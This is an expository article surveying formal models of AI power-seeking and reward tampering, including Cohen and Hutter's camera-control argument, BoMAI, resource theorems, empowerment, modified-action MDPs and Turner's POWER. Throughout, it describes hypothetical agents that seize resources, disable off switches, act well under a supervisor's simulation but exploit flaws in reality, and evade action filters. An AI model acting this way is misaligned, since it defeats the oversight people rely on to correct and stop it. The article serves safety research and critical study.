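*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay responding to the debate, argues that the story makes readers think of two different machines at once. One is a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder on top, whose programmers have already settled whose coffee it fetches, how much, and by what route. For this machine, "switch off the human" is just Button A, and pressing it would resemble an industrial accident. The other machine hears an English sentence and must work out the rest itself. The toy MDP describes something closer to the first machine, although people worry about the second.

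The essay then tries to strengthen LeCun's position. A general robot asked for coffee has to infer that the person wants a drink rather than dry grounds, that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills, and that downloading a picture of a cup doesn't count. It would be odd if the general principles that led it to the right answers here failed on whether it may kill someone while getting the coffee. So a machine that understands requests well might already have some safeguards without anyone adding them separately.

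In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replies that understanding a request is different from pursuing what the person meant. A robot built to satisfy as many requests as possible might fetch coffee perfectly while breeding creatures in the basement that constantly make easy requests. The distinction is sound even though the scenario is far-fetched, because a system can identify which actions people would object to and use that information to hide them.

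The same commenter makes a more useful point, that people can go through everything the cup-holder robot might do before they turn it on, and can put it in a room where none of it is dangerous. But they want a general system for problems whose solutions they can't list in advance. If so, the vagueness about actions in these stories matches a real feature of such systems, whose designers don't know all the available actions either. Not knowing which actions are available still isn't evidence that a takeover is among them, so an argument that such a system would seize resources needs a further premise.

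### Making the assumption explicit

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They argue that such an agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

In a summary for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent's experience therefore fits both a *distal* model, in which reward depends on the box, and a *proximal* model, in which it depends on what reaches the camera.

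The argument relies on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
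3. It isn't so strongly biased toward the distal model that it dismisses the proximal one from the start.
4. It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, that achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

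Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment to find out which of two models is correct. Cohen gives an example where it shouldn't, because one model seems a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. Since each reward is at most 1, the experiment is worth at most about five billionths. If instead the two models seem equally likely, a million rewards lie ahead, and controlling the camera would raise each one from 0.9 to 1, the experiment is worth up to 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 50,000.

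The test can be as simple as holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, so the agent from then on tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen notes that his assumption 3 fails for chess. He says a chess program would probably never run such a test, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that also describes the planet, the computer and the wires.

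Under the fifth and sixth assumptions, the agent's interest in the camera leads to a contest for resources. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might interfere with the camera, and more energy can always reduce the danger a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth", including the energy they need to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a contest over natural resources in general, with energy as the example.

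In the interview, Cohen considers an agent that can raise its chance of perfect reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If success means a million rewards of 1 and failure means none, this tiny improvement is worth

$$10^6 \times (10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) = 0.9,$$

almost as much as a whole extra reward. That calculation doesn't discount the future. With γ = 0.99, all future reward together is worth at most 100, and the same improvement is worth 0.00009. The agent would still prefer to have it for free, but almost any cost would outweigh it. So the demand for every last joule requires both a very long horizon and energy that costs the agent nothing. Cohen says it is unclear how a designer would build in a sense that spending energy is bad. If the penalty arrived through the camera, an agent that controlled the camera could simply remove it.

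### How rich is "rich enough"?

The paperclip and coffee stories leave the agent's actions unspecified, and Assumption 5 fills that gap. Since two buttons can reproduce any finite list of actions, "rich enough" has to refer to the states an agent can reach. An agent that can write to people could plausibly bring about anything people can do, if it can persuade or pay them.

For an agent like that, the assumption is reasonable as a default. It is weaker as a claim about any given system, because failing to prove that something is impossible is often poor evidence that it is possible. Nobody can prove that an email assistant couldn't eventually gain control of a power grid, but its permissions, its spending limits and the people who read its messages may still prevent it. The assumption allows for such limits only through the word "probably", and Cohen and colleagues don't derive that probability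 from a model of the agent's outputs. Their argument passes the test for abstraction in one respect, because they state the missing detail as an assumption and a reader can see what to dispute.

### Objections and replies

Fin, one of the interviewers, suggests that an agent clever enough to defend the Earth from comets would find it easier to break into its own computer and set its reward to the maximum. Cohen replies that people would notice and switch the machine off, so the agent would also need to stop them. The agent also wouldn't gain by changing what its code treats as reward, because it would judge that plan by its current criterion, and the rewritten program would no longer pursue what the camera sees.

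Designers might try to teach the agent that tampering doesn't count by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to signal "ignore this". Cohen replies that the proximal model can accommodate this with a small change, so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He allows that enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and would like researchers to look into it.

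The interviewers also ask about a world with several powerful agents that hold each other in check. Cohen expects two equally capable agents to cooperate, since one comet defence could protect both their rewards, and the arrangement that used the fewest resources would leave people out. He thinks an agent rewarded for thwarting another would be an unstable defence, because either side might gain a lasting advantage. These replies are less convincing than the formal part of the argument, because they assume that the agents can make a deal and trust it, and that people can't design agents that wouldn't benefit from cooperating. Fin points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is very hard.

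*Reward is not the optimization target* raises a different difficulty, since the agent it describes doesn't aim at reward. Cohen asks listeners to set aside the word "reward" and imagine an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do. If it can also tamper with that evidence, the problem returns. Critics answer that a person can study a game's score closely and still not want points from cheating, just as a monk can predict that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it. Cohen's example shows that such an agent must learn from the score, but not that it would value the score after learning that the score no longer reflected how well it was playing.

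Cohen accepts that assumption 4 fails if an agent maximises only its next few rewards, because an experiment would then take up a large share of that period. He also doubts that the argument applies to agents that are only somewhat advanced. Such an agent couldn't win a contest with people, who would shut it down if it did anything that looked bad, so a takeover attempt would be a poor way to maximise its reward.

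### When the outside world changes too late

An earlier paper that Cohen and Hutter wrote with Badri Vellambi, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, shows how the incentive can disappear even though the agent's outputs remain very flexible. BoMAI, the agent in that paper, prints text on a screen in a sealed room. A human operator in the room types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends first, and any steps left in it receive a reward of 0. BoMAI picks each action to maximise only the reward that remains in the current episode:

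$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,\,j')}\right],$$

where *i* is the episode, *j* the current step and *m* the number of steps in an episode.

BoMAI's text could in principle persuade the operator to do almost anything. Suppose that an episode has ten steps, that BoMAI normally earns 0.8 per step, and that after step 4 it could persuade the operator to leave the room and seize control of its future rewards. Leaving would end the episode, so BoMAI would lose the last six rewards, worth 4.8, and gain nothing that it counts. An agent that also cared about 999 later episodes, and expected to raise every reward in them from 0.8 to 1, would gain 1,998 for the same loss. The two agents have the same action space and the same door, and differ only in the period over which they add up reward.

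This is compatible with the 2022 argument, because assumption 5 applies only where theory can't rule an achievement out, and here it can. If no information leaves the room while the door is shut, BoMAI's actions can't affect the current episode's reward through the outside world. The paper concludes that even an all-knowing BoMAI would have no use for power outside the room.

BoMAI isn't all-knowing, however, so its behavior also depends on what it believes about its reward. It might believe that its real reward is the number in a memory cell, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, its past observations can't rule this out. The memory penalty is meant to steer BoMAI away from this belief, but the guarantee depends on the unproven assumption behind the penalty. The design also requires far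 too much computation to run, since BoMAI has to consider a vast set of possible worlds.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, describes any power that BoMAI would seek as "bounded in scope to within the box". But the operator is also in the box, and BoMAI has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The operator eventually leaves the box believing those answers. The earlier paper suggests that people could catch such errors by asking BoMAI, in a later episode, for the best argument against its own proposal, but they would still have to judge which of its two arguments was right.

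## How can a model represent an agent that gains new abilities?

BoMAI can do the same things in its thousandth episode as in its first. The agents that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind acquire money or computers so that they can do more over time. For example, a program that earns enough to rent a server can run calculations it couldn't run before. There are several ways to represent this change starting from a fixed list of actions. Some add something to the list, and others only describe the same model in different words.

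### Action sets that depend on the state

The simplest way is to let the available actions depend on the state, as they do for Sutton and Barto's robot. For example, if a program can rent a server only when its account holds at least $100, it gains that ability by earning enough money. The same model can be written with a fixed list of actions. The designer could make "rent" available in every state and write the transition function so that, when the account holds less than $100, choosing it has the same effect as some action already allowed in that state.

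*Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) studies action sets that vary from one task to the next. In its example, a robot hanging a picture should start with a nail if it has a hammer, but otherwise the nail is useless and the robot should use tape and a hook. A state that records only the robot and the wall isn't Markov, because what can happen later also depends on which actions are available. Following earlier work by Craig Boutilier and colleagues, the paper adds the set of available actions to the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP.

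What they really change is the policy. An ordinary softmax policy has one output for each listed action, so it has no way to score a new one. In their design, every action a comes with a description c<sub>a</sub>, such as numbers that summarize how a tool behaves, and the network scores the description in light of the available set A:

$$\pi(a \mid s, A) = \frac{e^{h(s,\,c_a,\,A)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{h(s,\,c_b,\,A)}}$$

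A network that uses descriptions of actions can score an action that was not in its training. In a simulated recommender system, the agent trained with 250 items and then had to recommend from another 250, with 20 available in each episode. Someone still has to give the agent the new actions and their descriptions.

### Courses of action treated as single choices

An agent can also become more capable by turning a sequence of actions it has worked out into a routine. Sutton and colleagues call such a routine an *option*. It consists of a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For "open the door", the agent can start wherever there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step.

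Adding options can't raise the best achievable value, because the agent could have picked the same primitive actions one at a time. An agent that can choose only from its options may do worse. Sutton and colleagues illustrate both points with a grid of four rooms, where a move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time. Each room has two options, one leading to each of its two doorways. When the goal is a doorway, planning with these options finds an optimal policy in two passes over the grid, while planning with single moves extends the correct values by one cell per pass. When the goal is in the middle of a room, an agent that has only the doorway options reaches it only by chance.

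So options affect how quickly an agent finds a good plan, which can matter greatly if it learns by trial and error. With four primitive actions, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of fifty steps. Suppose the agent has four ten-step routines, and the rewarding plan consists of five of these in a row, counting repeats. It then has only 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations to search. But routines that don't suit the task hinder the search, and Sutton and colleagues cite research in which adding options slowed planning.

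### Actions the agent hasn't discovered

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models a decision maker that knows only some of its actions and realizes there may be others. For example, someone new to a video game might try only the arrow keys, not knowing that the game also responds to eye movements in front of the webcam. The model includes an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. If *j* actions remain hidden and the agent has already explored *t* − 1 times without success, the next attempt reveals one with probability D(j,t).

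With one hidden action, the probability that the agent still hasn't found it after *T* attempts is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - D(1,t)\bigr).$$

If each attempt to find a missing action has a 1% chance of success, the probability that the agent still hasn't found it after 500 attempts is about 0.7%. But the chance may shrink as the search goes on, as it does for a mathematician who begins to suspect that the proof she is looking for doesn't exist. If the chance on attempt t is 1/(t+1)² (1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second), the probability that the first T attempts all fail is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which approaches one half but never reaches it. An agent that explores forever then has only an even chance of finding the action, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action would bring.

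Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act nearly optimally if the sum of these chances, D(1,1) + D(1,2) + …, is infinite, although this may take exponentially long if the sum grows very slowly. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there are problems of this kind that no learning method can reliably solve.

Unlike the standard model, an MDP with unawareness separates what an agent can do from what it knows it can do. But the underlying MDP still contains every action from the beginning. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) describes the actions to be discovered as the few "useful" ones among an extremely large number. In that sense, a language model that can output any string of tokens has no new outputs to discover. It can only learn that a string has an effect it didn't know about, such as a command that starts a server.

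### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put resources into the model explicitly, to give Omohundro's argument a mathematical form. Their universe consists of *n* regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. It also holds a pool of resources, R<sup>t</sup>, and assigns a share of it, R<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>, to each region *i*. What the agent can do in a region depends on that share. Its action may use the resources up, return them or produce new ones, so the pool at the next step is

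$$R^{t+1} = \Bigl(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Bigr) \;\cup\; \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

The agent's pool of resources consists of what it held back and what it gets out of the regions. Resources needn't be physical. For example, a technology is a resource that makes certain actions available. A spacecraft could be a resource that lets the agent affect a region where its actions previously did nothing. Each region's full set of possible actions is fixed, so this is again a state-dependent action set, with the pool of resources as part of the state.

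The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and picks the strategy with the highest total. The theorems deal with a region to which the agent is *indifferent*, meaning that every state of the region has the same utility. They use two further definitions:

- An action is *null* if it yields no resources beyond those the agent put in.
- A *cheap lunch* is a strategy for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action is not null.

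Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because it requires every step to return what it used. A panel that takes five steps to return the energy used to make it would qualify only if the modeler chose longer steps.

Theorem 1 applies when a region the agent is indifferent to contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources some optimal strategy hasn't assigned to other regions. In that case, some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the region. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original strategy. This never shrinks the pool of resources, so the agent can still do everything it planned elsewhere, and it doesn't care what happens to this region. But the agent may gain nothing, in which case leaving the region alone is equally good.

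Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it isn't. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without using anything from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere that is worth *b*, and *b* is greater than *u*, then every optimal strategy takes a non-null action here. Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about the region. If Δ is the largest difference in utility between any two of the region's states, the conclusion still holds as long as

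$$b > u + \Delta.$$

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy universe in which each region is a row of *m* bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step and in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which permanently turns it into X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the total number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by that region's weight. They show that if a region has a weight of zero and the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

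To illustrate the theorems, suppose region A starts as 0000 with a weight of 1, and region H, where people live, starts as 1111 with a weight of *w*. If the agent leaves H alone, it must burn two of A's bits to get the energy to change the other two, so its utility is 2 + 4*w*. If it burns all of H, it can change all four bits in A, for a utility of 4. It therefore burns H when *w* is below one half. This is the condition in Theorem 3, with b = 4, u = 2 and Δ = 4*w*.

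When *w* is above one half, the agent leaves H alone, but only because H is already in the agent's favorite state. Suppose instead that H starts as 1100 and *w* is 0.6. The condition in Theorem 3 then fails, since 4 is less than 4.4, but every optimal strategy burns H's two zeros because the energy is more valuable in A. So a region isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue more generally that an agent with some concern for a region will rearrange it to suit the agent's own values, which are unlikely to match people's preferences.

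The model can be applied to Earth, where a square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Some critics have argued that a powerful machine would leave people alone because space has far more resources, but the machine could take both. Showing that it would spare Earth requires showing that taking Earth's resources would use up more than they are worth. The model also implies that an agent would trade with people only as long as it couldn't get more by force.

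These conclusions follow from a model that makes taking resources easy. The agent knows the result of every strategy, and how long a strategy takes doesn't matter because only the final state counts. If people fought back and destroyed more than the agent gained, as Zador expected, taking resources would be a net loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that maximizing utility this way assumes something close to omniscience, and that their model may have little bearing on which strategies a limited system would find.

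The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether results of this kind support predictions of catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In terms of Theorem 3, he has a very large Δ. An AI system's Δ would depend on how people built and trained it, which the theorem doesn't cover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad adds a small test with the language model GPT-4o. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. Its answer was no, and it gave moral reasons. This suggests that the model can recognize the harm, but it's weak evidence about Δ, because GPT-4o was only answering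 a question and agreeing wouldn't have brought it closer to a cure.

### Growth without limit

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that all their sets are finite, so their agent can gain resources only until it has everything in the model. The same is true of any MDP with finitely many states. However one measures the agent's resources, some state has the largest amount, and adding actions can't raise that maximum unless the modeler also adds states. Growth can continue forever only if the model has infinitely many states, but two actions are enough.

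Suppose an agent starts with a stock of 1. "Invest" doubles the stock and pays nothing. "Spend" pays a reward equal to the stock and ends the run. If the agent invests *t* times and then spends, it receives 2<sup>t</sup>, discounted by γ<sup>t</sup>, so the payoff is

$$\gamma^t \times 2^t = (2\gamma)^t.$$

| Investments before spending | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
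| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 357 |

With γ = 0.4, the agent should spend at once. With γ = 0.9, each further investment multiplies the payoff by 1.8, so the agent can always do better by planning one more investment. But an agent that invests forever receives nothing, so no optimal policy exists. Randomizing doesn't help, because investing with probability 2/3 at every step and investing with probability 3/4 both have infinite expected payoff, and so can't be ranked by expected reward. Finite MDPs are guaranteed to have optimal policies, but this MDP isn't finite, because the stock can take infinitely many values.

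Now suppose the stock stops growing after ten doublings, at 1,024. The model is then finite, and for any γ above 0.5 the optimal policy is to invest ten times and then spend. An eleventh investment would only delay the reward. The agent has the same two actions with or without the cap. How much it accumulates depends on its patience, the growth rate and the size of the cap. If growth were 5% per step instead of 100%, investing would be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.952. The physical universe presumably sets a cap too, but if that cap were two hundred doublings, a patient agent would have a reason to invest two hundred times.

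The number of times the agent invests also depends on the reward for spending. If that reward were 1 − 1/stock, which is always less than 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 would invest three times and then spend, even with no cap on the stock. By then it could get 0.875 immediately, and another doubling would add too little to justify the delay.

### Measuring what an agent can do

It would be useful to have a way of saying how much an agent can do in a given state without first choosing a goal for it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. It treats the agent's actions as messages sent through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the *channel capacity* from the next *n* actions to the observation that follows them, which is the largest amount of information that the actions could convey:

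$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_{n+1} \mid s)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which the observation reduces uncertainty about which actions the agent took, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If each action always has the same effect in a given situation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. A robot that can move one cell in any of four directions and sees its own position has 2 bits of one-step empowerment in the middle of a room. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it in place, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. For example, two buttons that each produce the other's effect 10% of the time provide about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

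The robot's empowerment depends on which actuators and sensors the modeler includes. If the robot can also flip a light switch as a fifth action, and can see whether the light is on, its empowerment in the middle of the room rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it can move and flip the switch in the same step, its empowerment is 3 bits. If its only sensor detects the color of a uniformly gray floor, its empowerment is zero. The two-button encoding doesn't change which positions the robot can reach, but it reduces one-step empowerment to zero because a single press doesn't move the robot. Over two presses, empowerment is again 2 bits.

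Empowerment also counts all distinguishable outcomes equally. A remote control that selects among 1,000 television channels gives about 10 bits, while a lever that opens or closes a dam gives 1 bit. Money increases an agent's empowerment only if the chosen observations show what the money can buy. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, addresses part of this problem because it is based on how much reward an agent could obtain instead of how many outcomes it could distinguish.

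### When the output channel is part of the world

In the models so far, the agent can choose again at the next step whatever happens in the world. A real system's outputs pass through parts of the world that can break or change, such as a motor, a cable or a user account. *Embedded agency*, a term associated with the researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is the study of agents that are parts of their environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model gives the agent a special place in the laws of physics, which makes self-preservation awkward to analyze.

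An ordinary MDP can represent an agent losing its output channel as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest something similar as a crude model of death. They also suggest representing extra computing power by letting an agent act once every hundred turns at first and more often later. They call such solutions ad hoc, because the modeler has to decide in advance which changes to the agent are possible.

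Copying is harder to represent. If a program copies itself to a second computer, the two programs receive different observations and produce different outputs, but the standard loop has only one observation and one action per step. The modeler can treat the two outputs as one combined action. But then each copy has to choose its part of the action without seeing everything the other sees, and the model has to allow from the start for every copy that might ever exist.

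Someone may also alter the agent's outputs before they take effect, for instance by blocking a command. A modeler could treat this as part of the environment's response to the agent's choice, or as a change in which action the agent takes. Which description the modeler uses can change what the agent learns.

### Learning when actions are modified

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines a *modified-action MDP*, which adds a function P<sub>A</sub>(a|π,s) to an MDP. The function gives the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is π(a|s). Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor that tests the policy in a simulation before letting the agent act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew the model's causal diagram to show that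 the agent's decision can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification.

Learning algorithms that find the same policies in an ordinary MDP can behave differently here. *Q-learning* estimates a value Q(s,a) for every action in every state. After an action leads to reward *R* and a new state S′, it moves the estimate toward

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a').$$

Q-learning uses the maximum estimated value over the possible next actions, so its estimates ignore any chance that a supervisor will block the best one. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal if nobody modified the actions. The proof requires that every action be carried out infinitely often in every state, which fails if a supervisor always blocks a particular action.

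A related algorithm, *Sarsa*, replaces the best next action with one from the agent's current policy. It has two versions when someone modifies the agent's actions. Virtual Sarsa uses an action from the agent's policy and ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, so it takes future modifications into account but ignores the one that may affect its present choice. *Evolution strategies* try variations of a whole policy and favor those that earn more reward, so they respond to every kind of modification.

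Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small environment where the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same choices earn 2 and 3. But before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. The last column gives the average undiscounted reward, calculated from these numbers.

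| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

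Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Completing the task honestly in both the simulation and reality would earn a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies found a policy that earns more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

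They also used two grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. In both worlds the agent's chosen actions can be overridden, and an algorithm that takes this into account in one world also does so in the other.

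A designer can get the desired behavior in both cases by modeling them differently. The interruption is still modeled as a modified action. For the whisky, the software records the move the agent chose, not the random one it made, and treats the stumbling as part of the transition function. A Q-learning agent then learns that moves work badly after whisky, and avoids the bottle. This works only if the modification depends only on what the policy selects in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor that simulates the whole policy.

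The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, which is impossible for a system as large as a language model. But they show that two agents with the same actions, rewards and off switch can differ in whether they learn to disable the switch. An agent may also learn to defeat a filter on its actions. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to get past a learned filter by producing adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a neural network.

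## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal agents?

Russell's coffee robot and the agent in Langlois and Everitt's grid world both had a reason to disable an off switch. But each had a single reward function chosen for the example, and a skeptic can always choose another under which the agent lets people switch it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines what is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. It was partly a response to the 2019 debate between Russell, LeCun and others. Its theorems do not assume a survival instinct and depend only on which states an agent can reach.

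### Futures without rewards

Turner and colleagues remove the reward function from a finite MDP and describe what the agent could do by the states it would visit. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from state s is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where **e**<sub>x</sub> is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place for state x. It gives the number of visits to each state, with a visit at step t counting as γ<sup>t</sup> of a visit. If a reward function R pays a fixed amount for each step in each state, the policy is worth

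$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma) = \sum_x f^{\pi,s}_x(\gamma)\, R(x).$$

So the environment determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function only determines which of them is best.

A small example can illustrate most of the theory. An agent at Start can press "left" or "right". Left takes it to L, a *terminal state*, which it can never leave. Right takes it to a hub, where it chooses among three terminal states, A, B and C. With γ = 0.9, its possible futures are:

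| Course of action | Start | L | Hub | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Right, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). If the reward per step is 0.7 at L, 0.2 at the hub, 0.8 at A and 0 in the other states, going left has a value of 6.3 and going right to A has a value of 6.66.

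### POWER

One philosophical view holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V* of a state measures how well an agent starting there can achieve one goal, so Turner and colleagues average it over many reward functions. The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for being in the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. They therefore subtract that reward and rescale the rest:

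$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in L has to stay there, so V* − R is γR(L)/(1 − γ). The factor in front reduces this to R(L), which averages 1/2. An agent in the hub goes to the best of A, B and C, and the same calculation gives the average of the highest of three draws. For n draws, the chance that all of them are below x is x<sup>n</sup>, so the highest averages

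$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 3/4 for the hub. In this example, both results hold for every γ above 0.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER, so going right here seeks more POWER than going left. But Start has a POWER of 4/5 as γ approaches 1, because all four terminal states are still available there, so going right still reduces the agent's POWER, though by less than going left does. When the agent moves on from the hub to A, its POWER falls to 1/2, the same as in L. The agent keeps its options open just long enough to use one of them, whereas Omohundro predicted open-ended gathering of resources. Each extra option also adds less POWER than the one before. With 99 terminal states the hub's POWER would be 0.99, and with 999 it would be 0.999.

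How often an action is optimal is a separate quantity. Let M be the highest reward among A, B and C. Left pays R(L) at every step, while right pays R(Hub) once and then M forever. After rescaling, right is better when

$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{Hub}) + \gamma M > R(L).$$

The chance that a uniform draw falls below a number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the probability that right is optimal is the average of the left-hand side:

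$$P(\text{right is optimal}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

If the agent cares only about the next step, the two actions are equally likely to be optimal. With γ = 0.9, right is optimal with probability 72.5%. As γ approaches 1, this probability approaches 3/4, because each terminal state is equally likely to have the highest reward and right leads to three of the four. The hub's POWER is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. If left led to two terminal states, right would be optimal with probability 3/5, and the hub's POWER would still be 3/4.

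Like empowerment, POWER depends on choices the modeler makes. If the agent can choose only once and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the remote control with 1,000 channels has a POWER of about 0.999 and the lever that opens or closes a dam has 0.667. If the rewards for channels instead all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the remote control has a POWER of at most 0.51, which is less than the lever's. POWER does avoid one arbitrary choice that empowerment requires, the number of steps to look ahead. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, while its POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

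### What "most reward functions" means

The uniform distribution treats all states alike, which may look like assuming the conclusion. If the reward is certain to be 1 in L and 0 everywhere else, L has a POWER of 1 and the hub has none. To get results that hold whatever distribution one starts from, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that such shuffling can produce. Right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

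$$\bigl|\{R' : \text{right beats left}\}\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\{R' : \text{left beats right}\}\bigr|.$$

Their full definition shuffles probability distributions over reward functions. A single known reward function is then just a distribution with no uncertainty in it.

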